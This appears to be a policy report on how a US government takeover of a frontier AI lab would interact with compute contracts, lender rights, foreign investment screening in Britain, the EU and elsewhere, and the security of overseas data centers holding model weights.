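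Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its Colossus data centers, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. After those dates, SpaceX would not need a change-of-control clause to leave if it disliked Anthropic's new owner. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite.

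The large cloud companies have much firmer contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's share is $110 billion through April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

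These accounts explain when Anthropic can leave, but they don't settle whether Amazon could leave if the government took over Anthropic. The answer may not be public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits to the IPO filing, including a chip lease and a credit agreement, but apparently none of the main cloud supply contracts.

Anthropic's structure makes it harder to say what would count as a change of control. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven founders. Under a definition like CoreWeave's, the government would gain control by acquiring that share, but not by buying all the others. A separate trust elects most of the directors. If the government acquired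 the trust's powers instead, it could choose most of the board, perhaps without triggering a clause that counts only shareholders' votes.

### Whether the government is a "person"

In bonds and loans, the trigger is often a "person" acquiring most of a company's votes. The Supreme Court normally presumes that this word excludes the federal government when Congress uses it in a statute, so a government lawyer might argue that the United States isn't a person under the contract either. But section 3(a)(9) of the Securities Exchange Act expressly includes a "government, or political subdivision, agency, or instrumentality of a government", so a contract that borrows the Act's definition would cover a purchase by the Treasury. Many contracts have their own definition, and most of those include governments too. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI largely avoids the problem because it defines control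 by the size of the holding and doesn't require the holder to be a person.

### Land, partners and electricity

The consents the government needs depend on which company it buys. If it bought a lab that only rents chips, it usually wouldn't need the landlord's consent, because the cloud supplier would still be the building's tenant. It might need that consent if it bought the supplier, or a lab that leased sites itself. Anthropic has begun to lease sites through a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and Anthropic rents the capacity.

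The land may be under a ground lease, in which a developer rents a plot for several decades and puts up its own building. These leases often treat a change in the tenant's majority owner as a transfer that needs the landowner's approval. If the landowner ends the lease, it may keep the building, and the companies using the chips inside lose their place there. A compute contract can also end before it starts if the supplier fails to get a lease. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease for its facility.

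Joint venture agreements often let one partner buy out the other if the other gets a new owner. While Nscale and Aker each owned half of the Narvik site, a buyer of Nscale would probably have had to negotiate with Aker. In AAP's *Nscale Raises $2 Billion in Series C*, Aker's chief executive describes their merger of March 2026 as putting "delivery and governance under one roof". The merger also removed Aker's possible veto over a sale of Nscale, though Nordkraft may have gained one through its newer venture with Nscale.

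Power companies mainly want assurance that the customer will pay, since they may build a substation or reserve output for that customer years ahead. They often ask the customer's parent company for a guarantee. A private buyer can sign a new guarantee on the day it takes over, but the Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal officials to promise money that Congress hasn't provided. If the old parent's guarantee lapsed, the data center could have no guarantor even though the federal government owned it.

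### What lenders can demand

Cloud companies often buy chips through a subsidiary that borrows the money and holds the customer's contract. The customer's payments repay the loan, and if they stop, the lenders can take the chips and the contract. A credit agreement republished by the data service Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave used this arrangement for part of its first OpenAI contract. Such lenders usually restrict changes to the contract that secures their loan, so CoreWeave's managers may need the lenders' consent to settle new terms with the government.

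Some lenders might welcome a takeover. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that Nscale had no binding financing for its Anthropic contracts, worth up to $44.6 billion, when it filed its prospectus in September. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Washington guaranteed Anthropic's payments, Nscale could probably borrow more easily. If Washington bought Anthropic's shares without guaranteeing the payments, lenders would still depend on Anthropic's revenue, which the government might cut by reserving the models for its own use.

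Anthropic also borrows from a supplier. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period". If the higher rate applied to all $42 billion, Anthropic would owe nearly $1.7 billion more in the first year. Before a takeover, the government would need to know whether an unapproved change of owner could start a Breach Period.

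Bondholders are harder to negotiate with because there may be thousands of them. Corporate bonds often let holders sell their bonds back to the company at 101% of face value after a change of control. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of bonds trading at 95% of face value. Nearly every holder would sell, and the lab would need up to $10.1 billion at once, $600 million more than the bonds' market value. If the bonds were trading at 103%, hardly anyone would sell. In bonds from stronger companies, the right often applies only if the bonds are also downgraded, and government backing would make a downgrade less likely.

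### When the law forces the change

Under the OpenAI agreement, neither side may assign the contract without consent "whether by operation of law or otherwise", with exceptions for affiliates and acquisitions. Transferring the contract to a federal agency by statute might therefore breach its terms. But New York law governs the contract, and Congress could override the clause. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with an order under the Act.

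A foreign court might not respect that protection. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets held by American banks, including their foreign branches. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank sued Bankers Trust in London for $131 million in an account there. The High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and nothing in English law forbade the payment. If an American statute cancelled OpenAI's contract with a British data center, the data center's owner could use the same reasoning to claim what it was owed under the contract.

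Companies usually protect themselves against some government interference with a force majeure clause, which excuses a failure to perform because of events outside their control. The OpenAI agreement lists "government actions or restrictions" among those events but doesn't excuse payment for services that CoreWeave performs. If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop using a site, OpenAI would probably still owe the fees. If Washington instead prevented CoreWeave from supplying the chips, OpenAI would owe nothing for the interruption and could cancel the affected order after 30 days.

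A government-owned lab might struggle to argue that the government's orders were outside its control. Poland's state sugar exporter, Rolimpex, faced this problem when the government banned sugar exports after a poor harvest in 1974 and it failed to deliver to a London trader. The House of Lords excused Rolimpex in 1978 because it was legally separate from the state and made its own commercial decisions. A lab that worked full time on a national project and had a board chosen by the president would have a weaker case.

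The host state can also interfere through the supplier. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. A Norwegian or Emirati supplier with the same clause could cut off an American project at its own government's demand without breaking its contract.

### Suing a company that a state owns

Landlords and lenders sign contracts assuming they can sue if the other side doesn't pay. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, so a supplier may worry about having the US government as a customer. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings. Under Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978, a contract for goods or services counts as commercial whatever the state uses them for. The US government could therefore face a British lawsuit over unpaid computing bills even if it had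 used the chips for intelligence work.

A British landlord with an American agency as its tenant might win a lawsuit for unpaid rent and still be unable to evict the agency. Under the Act, a court can't order a state to give up land without the state's written consent. Creditors can generally seize a state's property only if the state uses it for commercial purposes. Lenders would ask for a written waiver of immunity before they agreed to such a tenant.

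Landlords, cloud suppliers and lenders would have less to fear if OpenAI remained a company and the government only held its shares. British law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, and gives it immunity only when the case concerns an exercise of sovereign authority. Selling ChatGPT subscriptions clearly isn't one, though running a secret defense project might be. An American lab would face a similar problem if it wanted to sue a supplier owned by a Gulf state in a New York court, though American immunity law also has a commercial exception.

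### What consent might cost

Suppose the government takes over a lab that rents 200 MW of compute abroad for $500 million a month, with 24 months left on the contract. The supplier may terminate on 90 days' notice because the lab's owner has changed. If it gives notice immediately, the lab loses the last 21 months of the contract.

These numbers are invented, but SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic gives some idea of what a replacement would cost at short notice. PitchBook (2026) puts that contract at $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 MW, which is at most about $830 million a month for 200 MW. At the $800 million a month used in the example, instead of $500 million, the lab would pay an extra $6.3 billion over 21 months. A gap before the new site opened wouldn't change this figure if the lost work was worth the market rent.

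The lab would also have to move. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, so $2.5 billion is a reasonable estimate for a contract two thirds the size. That brings the total to $8.8 billion, the most the government should pay the supplier to stay.

The supplier has a minimum price as well, because it could rent the chips to someone else. If the site stood empty for two months and then earned $800 million a month for 19 months, the supplier would take in $15.2 billion. The existing contract would bring it $10.5 billion over the same period, so it should refuse any payment below $4.7 billion.

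| Billions of dollars | Market rent of $800 million a month | Market rent of $500 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of replacement compute | 6.3 | 0 |
| Cost of moving | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Most the government should pay | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Supplier's income from a new customer | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Supplier's income from the existing contract | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Least the supplier should accept | 4.7 | 0 |

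At the higher market rent, consent would cost between $4.7 billion and $8.8 billion, compared with $12 billion in rent for the whole 24 months. The final price would depend on how badly each side wanted a deal. If market rent fell to $500 million, the supplier would lose $1 billion by leaving, so the government could reasonably doubt a threat to leave. The rise in chip rents in early 2026 suggests that suppliers have the stronger position for now.

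The wording of the contract could change these figures considerably. If it barred the supplier from unreasonably withholding consent, a court might not let the supplier demand billions just because rents had risen. A long transition period would also help the lab. CoreWeave must keep serving OpenAI for some time after most terminations, although the period is redacted.

### Signs that a plan has overlooked consents

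Some omissions are visible without access to the contracts:

- The plan lists data centers by size or country but not the company that signed for each one. This makes it impossible to tell whose change of owner matters.
- The budget covers the shares but nothing for repurchasing bonds, replacing guarantees or paying suppliers to stay.
- The plan treats a "noncancellable" contract as a promise that the supplier will stay. In Anthropic's case, the published terms mostly concern what Anthropic owes.
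- Its authors assume that a right doesn't exist because they can't see it in a redacted contract.
- The government would announce the takeover and complete it on the same day, leaving no time to ask for consent or to obtain approval from foreign governments.
- The contracts with the lab's suppliers are there, but not the suppliers' own loans and leases.

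## Clearing foreign investment screening when the buyer is the US government

Foreign governments could object to a takeover even if every landlord and lender agreed to it. Most rich countries have investment screening, which lets officials review a foreign acquisition on security grounds, then block it or attach conditions. If the US government bought a lab in Delaware, it might need permission from the British, Irish and Australian governments, because the lab's subsidiaries in those countries would have a new ultimate owner.

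A government that blocks the sale of a small subsidiary can stop a much larger deal. In 2023 the American manufacturer Flowserve agreed to buy Velan, a Canadian valve maker whose French subsidiaries made parts for nuclear submarines. France blocked the sale of those subsidiaries, and Flowserve abandoned the whole purchase. Officials usually look harder at a foreign state than at a private company like Flowserve, since a state may use a business for political or military ends.

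Screening laws mostly deal with companies, so they matter less for the chips a lab rents abroad than for its foreign subsidiaries and staff. At the data center in Narvik, Norway, OpenAI would be a customer of Microsoft, so a US government purchase of OpenAI wouldn't change who owns the site. Buying Google would be harder to clear because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of its research there.

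### Britain

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, buyers need advance approval for some acquisitions of companies that carry out certain activities in Britain in 17 sensitive areas, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure, according to the government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*. Approval is required if the buyer's shares or votes would rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%, or if the buyer would gain enough votes to pass or block a class of resolutions. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) describes a plan to expand the list to 19 areas, which ministers intended to put to Parliament later that year.

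The Act can apply to an American parent that does sensitive work in Britain or has a British subsidiary that does. In the second case, the buyer indirectly acquires the subsidiary if an unbroken chain of majority stakes links the buyer to it. For this purpose, a shareholder with the right to appoint most of a company's directors has a majority stake, as does anyone with dominant influence over the company. The US government could therefore have to file in Britain even if it took only the OpenAI Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's board.

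An acquisition that needs British approval is void if the buyer completes it without that approval, and the civil penalty can reach 5% of the buyer's worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater. Britain would struggle to collect a penalty from the US Treasury, and it couldn't cancel a share transfer in Delaware. But a British court might refuse to recognize the Treasury's indirect control of the British subsidiary, which would leave its directors and banks unsure who was in charge.

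Signing contracts instead of buying shares wouldn't avoid the Act, because a contract that lets someone use another company's equipment can count as acquiring an asset. Nobody has to report that kind of acquisition, but ministers can call it in for review. They can also undo completed deals. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before.

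Officials aim to accept a filing within five working days. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, which can take another 75. The two stages can take 105 working days in total, or about five months. Time officials spend waiting for information they have formally demanded during the assessment doesn't count toward its limit.

### The European Union before and after January 2028

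The EU is replacing its screening rules. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* says the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, each member state uses its own law within a looser EU framework. Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation* reports that Germany plans to adopt the new rules early.

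Ireland matters most for OpenAI, whose main European subsidiary is there. In *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026), Arthur Cox expects the new regulation to have important implications for the country's Screening of Third Country Transactions Act 2023. Under that Act, the minister has 90 days to decide and can extend this to 135.

Once the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) applies, every member state must require prior authorization for foreign purchases of companies that research or develop listed AI technologies. The requirement also covers purchases of companies that run digital infrastructure the host state considers critical, which could include cloud providers. The regulation doesn't require prior authorization for building a new data center, though a member state may choose to screen it.

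The regulation has no separate rule for the takeover of an American parent. It exempts reorganizations within a corporate group, but the exemption is meant for cases where no new foreign investor gains control of a company above the European one. This implies that the regulation covers a change in the parent's ownership. Mondaq also interprets the revised definition of an investment as covering many indirect acquisitions.

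Sanders's levy might fall outside the definition, which refers to an investor who makes capital available, because the US government would take stock without paying for it. A host state worried about the takeover would probably reject that argument or rely on a broader national law.

If a foreign government controls the buyer of a sensitive company in the EU, the host state must notify the European Commission and all other member states within 15 days of the filing. They can comment, but the host state decides. Evidence of government control can include public funding, state-appointed directors or a golden share. If the US government held a golden share in OpenAI, OpenAI could therefore count as a state-controlled investor and would then face this wider review whenever it bought a sensitive European company.

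The initial review can take 45 days, and the regulation sets no time limit for the in-depth investigation that may follow. If a government completed a takeover without the required filing, authorities could still review the takeover for at least two years afterwards.

### Norway, Canada and the Asia-Pacific

The new regulation doesn't bind Norway, which is outside the EU. Norway's Security Act requires notice of large share purchases, but only in companies that a ministry has placed under the Act. The threshold was originally one third of the shares, and in 2023 parliament voted to lower it to 10%. The ministry has 60 working days to approve a purchase or pass it to the cabinet. The cabinet can also stop other deals that threaten national security. In 2021 it used the Act to stop Rolls-Royce from selling the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company.

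HSF Kramer's *Foreign investment regulation* (2026) explains that a 1975 Act allows Australia's Treasurer to permit an investment, impose conditions on it or prohibit it. Foreign governments have generally needed approval for stakes of 10% or more in Australian businesses, whatever the price. The decision period is usually 30 days but can be extended to 120.

In Canada, ministers can review even a minority investment on security grounds, and a full review can last up to 200 days, or longer if the investor agrees. US investors can face these reviews despite the close ties between the two economies. Walker's *Guarding the 49th Parallel* describes how both countries have expanded their reviews of foreign investment, including deals across their shared border.

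Japan has required foreign investors to give notice before buying as little as 1% of a listed company in a sensitive business, and most foreign state investors can't use the exemptions open to private funds. The waiting period can last up to five months. But the law has traditionally covered purchases of shares in the Japanese company itself, so buying its American parent might not require a filing. A planner would have to check whether Japan now covers such purchases. South Korea's controls also focus on Korean companies, especially those with technologies the state has designated as nationally important.

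India's strictest screening applies to investors from countries that share a land border with it, so the US government would not face it. Indian competition law could still apply. Since 2024 it has covered deals worth more than 20 billion rupees, a little over $200 million, if the target has substantial operations in India. The review can take 150 days.

### Why the UAE is different

G42, which is building the Stargate facilities in Abu Dhabi, is an Emirati company. A takeover of OpenAI wouldn't transfer any shares in G42, so regulators would have little to review under a law on foreign purchases of local companies. OpenAI might still need clearance under Emirati competition law if its sales in the relevant local market exceeded 300 million dirhams, about $82 million.

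Even without a screening case, the UAE would have some leverage with OpenAI's new owner. Its national security adviser controls G42, OpenAI's landlord, and could raise any concerns in that role.

### Merger control and foreign subsidies

Other reviews can run alongside screening, as A&O Shearman's *What defense investors need to know about FDI and antitrust screening regimes* points out. One is merger control, which protects competition and can apply to a nationalization. In 2009, for example, the European Commission reviewed and cleared the German state's takeover of the failing bank Hypo Real Estate.

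Under the main EU test, the buyer and the target must have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and each must have EU sales above €250 million. A new federal agency with no other business wouldn't meet the second condition, so it would have to file only if the Commission counted the sales of other businesses the US government controls. Member states might still require filings under their own lower thresholds. An EU merger review can last 160 working days.

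The Foreign Subsidies Regulation is a bigger problem for a government buyer. It lets the Commission investigate whether money from a non-EU state gives a company an unfair advantage in Europe. A change of control needs clearance if two conditions hold:

- The target has an establishment in the EU and EU sales of at least €500 million.
- The companies involved have received more than €50 million from non-EU states in the previous three years.

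Ordinary sales to a government count towards the €50 million threshold, so a lab with a few large federal contracts could exceed it before any takeover. A federal holding company that used Treasury money to buy the lab would exceed it too. The review can take 150 working days, and the parties can't complete the deal until it ends.

### Three sizes of stake

A passive 10% stake should need few filings. It is below Britain's 25% filing threshold, and the EU regulation excludes purely financial purchases. Britain could still call in the purchase for review if the stake gave the US government material influence over the company's policy. The official guidance gives the example of a 20% investor who is the largest shareholder and whose expertise sways the others. The US government might have similar influence with 10%, because it also regulates the lab and buys its services.

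In its *Form 8-K* (2025), Intel warned that having the US government as a significant shareholder, even a largely passive one, could subject it to "foreign subsidy laws" or other restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its revenue in 2024. It also mentioned possible adverse reactions from customers and foreign governments. Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that any country was about to act. The parties signed the agreement on 22 August and closed the deal on 27 August (Intel, 2025).

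If the US government holds 50% of a lab's votes, whether it needs British approval depends on the lab's structure. It needs approval if the American parent itself does sensitive work in Britain, because its stake has passed 25%. If only a British subsidiary does that work, the US government would need approval only if it held a majority of the parent's votes, which 50% is not, or the right to choose most of the parent's directors. Ministers could call in the deal under either structure, since half the votes would surely give material influence. EU competition law normally treats a shareholder that can veto a company's strategic decisions as having control, so a 50% stake could also need EU merger and subsidy clearance.

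Full ownership removes most of these doubts. The table assumes the lab has a subsidiary doing sensitive work in each country. The waits listed are the longest the law allows without the buyer's agreement, except that those for the two EU competition reviews also include extensions the parties can request or accept.

| Rules | Passive 10% | 50% of votes | Full ownership | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
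| British screening | No filing, but review possible | Depends on structure; review possible | Filing | 105 working days, plus pauses |
| Irish screening | Probably none | Probably a filing | Filing | 135 days |
| EU screening regulation, from 2028 | None if purely financial | Filing | Filing | 45 days, then no EU limit |
| Norwegian Security Act | Only for designated companies | Only for designated companies | Only for designated companies | 60 working days, longer in cabinet |
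| Australian screening | Possible filing | Probably a filing | Filing | 120 days |
| Canadian security review | Review possible | Review possible | Review possible | 200 days |
| Japanese screening | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Five months if it applies |
| Indian competition law | Probably none | Filing if above the deal threshold | Filing if above the deal threshold | 150 days |
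| EU merger control | None | Depends on the buyer's other businesses | Depends on the buyer's other businesses | 160 working days |
| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | None | Probably a filing | Probably a filing | 150 working days |
| Emirati competition law | None | Possible filing | Possible filing | 135 days |

Directing a lab without acquiring any shares would usually avoid these filings, which is an advantage of soft nationalization when a government needs to act quickly. However, the EU regulation also covers some contracts that give an investor real influence.

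### How long a crisis would have to wait

The reviews can run at the same time, so the wait for full ownership is at most seven or eight months, unless a member state opens an in-depth investigation with no deadline. Most reviews finish much sooner. The UK government's consultation response on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* reports that the government clears most deals within 30 working days. Even six weeks is a long time if the US government has discovered that a lab's weights are being stolen or that a rival is about to overtake it.

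Britain speeds up a review only in exceptional circumstances, and its guidance mainly concerns companies about to run out of money. The EU regulation lets a host state decide before other governments comment, but only if the host's own security or public order requires it. The US government would therefore need to persuade each host that the emergency affected it too. That might work if the danger was an AI system nobody could control, but it would be harder if the aim was to keep an American lead.

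Filing early would save time but make the deal harder to keep secret. Britain prefers to receive a filing once the terms are fairly stable, and if it calls in a deal for review, it must tell the target company. An EU filing by a state-controlled buyer goes to 26 other governments. Either disclosure could alert the lab's shareholders, who might then move assets out of reach, as Paribas did.

The US government could complete the American part of the acquisition first and leave foreign subsidiaries under independent managers until approvals arrived. This would also need preparation, because Britain treats some transfers within a corporate group as acquisitions. Moving a British subsidiary into a separate company could therefore itself require approval.

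### What the Netherlands did to Nexperia's owner

A government that didn't wait for clearance would be relying on host states to do nothing. The Dutch treatment of Nexperia, the company that Britain forced to sell its Welsh factory, shows how quickly a host can act against an owner it distrusts. Nexperia, which the Chinese company Wingtech bought in 2018, makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers.

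In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia, on a trade blacklist. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials later warned the Dutch to expect further trouble unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, barred Nexperia and 30 of its entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. He used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, so Wingtech's years of ownership did not protect it from the order.

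The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears disputes about how companies are run, moved just as fast, taking its first measures on 1 October. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports Wingtech's complaint that the judges acted "in a single day" without hearing its side. On 7 October the chamber suspended Zhang and, according to Nexperia, put nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it.

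China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. Beijing lifted the block after Trump met Xi Jinping, and in November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. Wingtech still didn't get its votes back, because the court's measures were separate from his order. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that in February 2026 the chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended, citing a badly handled conflict of interest and broken agreements with the ministry.

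Meanwhile the company was splitting in two. About 70% of its shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and the Chinese business began looking for new wafer supplies after the dispute broke out. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle. A month later, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) described the Chinese business as speeding up its separation from the European one.

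The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November the chamber confirmed that its appointed officials could seek investors for a minority or majority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest, and calls this expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or are currently seeking to divide the company.

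The chamber also ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in a Chinese lawsuit. Wingtech says the fines for breaking the chamber's orders could total up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China, where a court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August.

Suspending a director and taking away an owner's votes would work as well against an American owner as it did against Wingtech, a blacklisted Chinese company. If a Dutch court did this to a nationalized lab's local subsidiary, the US government would keep the weights on its servers at home but lose control of the staff and equipment in the Netherlands. Wingtech similarly kept control mainly of the business inside China. However, an ally would have far less reason to distrust Washington than the Dutch had to distrust Wingtech, and the allegations of mismanagement gave the court in that case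 a separate reason to act.

### Whether an ally would refuse

The general record of foreign investment screening gives only partial support to the view that no ally would block the US government. A&O Shearman's *Foreign investment control regimes reach far and hit hard* (2025) finds that most deals are cleared without conditions, and the new EU regulation allows a ban only in exceptional cases, when milder measures aren't enough. But these are mostly ordinary commercial deals, and a state takeover of a lab whose models run in foreign hospitals and ministries would be very unusual.

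Allies also block each other's companies, as France did with Flowserve. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which Trump approved five months later. The United States can't count on special treatment under the EU regulation, because the regulation forbids screening rules that discriminate between non-EU countries. The risks it lists include an investor's legal duty to share information for intelligence purposes. American law already lets agencies demand data from cloud companies, and the government might not even need a formal demand to get data from a lab it owned.

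Regulators are more likely to impose conditions on the purchase than to block it. In 2024 the European Commission let e&, a telecoms company controlled by the UAE, buy most of the Czech group PPF's telecoms business, but only after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee and to restrict its funding of the European operations. A similar condition would be awkward for a nationalized lab, because federal guarantees would reassure its lenders and the Commission might ask Washington to withdraw them.

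Other conditions could interfere with the project itself. A host country might insist on local directors, continued service for its public sector, or a ban on using the subsidiary's computers for military work. Britain could approve a takeover of Google on condition that DeepMind's research stayed in London. The US government would then own DeepMind but couldn't move the research to a guarded site in the American interior.

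## Deciding what to do with each foreign site

After taking over a lab and getting its approvals, the government would have to decide what to do with each data center the lab uses abroad. It has five main options:

- Bring the site into the project and train models there.
- Use it only for inference.
- Leave it with a private company outside the project.
- Sell it to the host state or an ally.
- Stop using it and try to move the chips.

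Keeping a site out of the project is easier to reverse than putting a model's weights there. An excluded site can join later, but once the weights have been at a site, the government can never be sure that nobody copied them, even if it closes the site the next day.

### What each option would gain and cost

Training at a foreign site would give the project more computing power when chips or electricity run short at home. The government would need its own guards and vetted staff there, and perhaps a new building. At a poorly chosen site, training runs might keep stopping, or chips might sit idle waiting for data from the United States. Theft might also go undetected. In a report on protecting model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

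Training abroad also puts research ideas at risk. A later RAND report finds that they are harder to protect than model weights because they leak through code, documents and conversations.

Using the site only for inference would keep the lab's foreign customers and free American chips for training. It could also help with the later stages of training. The main risk is still theft, and the government might learn of it only when a rival released a model that behaved suspiciously like its own.

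If a private company kept the site outside the project, the government would save the cost of securing it and give enemies less reason to attack it. But the project would lose the site's computing capacity, and the company would need a model to run, perhaps an older one under license. The company might also rent the chips to someone training a competing model. A customer that booked most of the site for months but seemed to have few users would be a warning sign of this.

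Selling a site would raise money and end the lab's obligations there, but only the site's owner can sell it. The buyer might use the capacity against American interests, and buying it back would be difficult while chips were scarce. It would be a bad sign if inspectors found chips missing or the new owner refused inspections.

Moving the chips to the United States would protect them from seizure and let the project use them there. The move would need the chip owner's consent and an American building with enough power and cooling, so chips still in a warehouse months later would be a sign of failure. If the lab only rents the site, the chips would normally stay when the lab leaves, and the landlord would look for another tenant, as Nscale did in Narvik.

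### Who controls the building

A planner should start with who physically controls the site, because that can rule out some uses however good the site is otherwise. Whoever controls the building chooses the guards, decides who can open the server racks, and can switch off the power. A lab's new owner gets these powers only if the lab had them.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including an armed break-in and a military takeover. It mostly assumes that a state stealing weights would be a foreign one acting in secret. It warns that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power to operate on their own soil. An American data center in such a country would have the same problem.

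The next question is whether the work needs the project's best weights. Without them, a site could still serve an older model or test code that a newer model had written elsewhere. It could also run experiments on small models, although those might reveal research ideas. If the government could tolerate losing everything in the building, it could accept a landlord it didn't fully trust.

### Why inference also puts the weights at risk

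Every site that does inference holds a working copy of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from several labs, would therefore confine both training and inference to "weight enclaves". These are isolated groups of machines, each inside a single building.

Inference for the public is harder to protect than training in one important way, because it needs an internet connection and training doesn't. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

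RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a system can keep out. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, while level 3 covers cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. Harris and Harris want the project to reach level 5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier labs are between levels 2 and 3. Labs don't publish their levels, so this is a personal guess, but it suggests that the average lab would struggle to protect its weights from a determined host state.

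Thiergart and colleagues hope to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Many of their requirements concern the design of buildings and chips, which companies must plan years ahead. A government that suddenly acquired a lab's foreign sites would have to use whatever protection the builders had included.

Confidential computing is one partial remedy. It keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the hardware, so the staff and software running a server can't read them. RAND's experts widely agreed that this was a promising next step. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor, and that chipmakers don't claim to stop physical attacks. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against a landlord or host state that can open the machines.

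Another remedy is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Sending out two terabytes of model weights over a line of one megabit per second would take about six months. That line could carry about 20,000 words of answers a second, which might be enough for a few thousand researchers or officials. But a site with 200,000 H100 equivalents, each producing 100 words a second, would need a line about a thousand times faster, and a thief who got full use of it could send out the weights in under five hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work.

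The government could also keep the decryption keys in the United States, so that a thief who stole the storage drives couldn't read them. This wouldn't protect weights that the chips were already using. The most reliable precaution is to send abroad only models that the government could tolerate having stolen, though foreign users would then get a worse service.

### Links between sites

To train one model together, two sites must keep combining their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange could take almost half an hour over a ten-gigabit line, while a training step may last less than a minute. A line a hundred times faster would cut the exchange to 16 seconds. Engineers can compress the changes or exchange them less often, but most public results with these methods come from much smaller models.

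Fast links also make theft easier. Thiergart and colleagues would limit the data leaving each enclave and send anything larger on encrypted drives. They accept that this may make joint training infeasible, but suggest that sites might manage some later-stage training by exchanging data once a day by courier. Two sites in Texas could perhaps do this, but it would be hard between Texas and Abu Dhabi, a flight of about 16 hours.

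They also leave open whether any long-distance connection could be safe from the best-equipped states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Until someone settles this, a project that takes security seriously should assume that a foreign site can train only models that fit on its own chips.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed close to one in Bahrain. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which protect against intruders but not drones.

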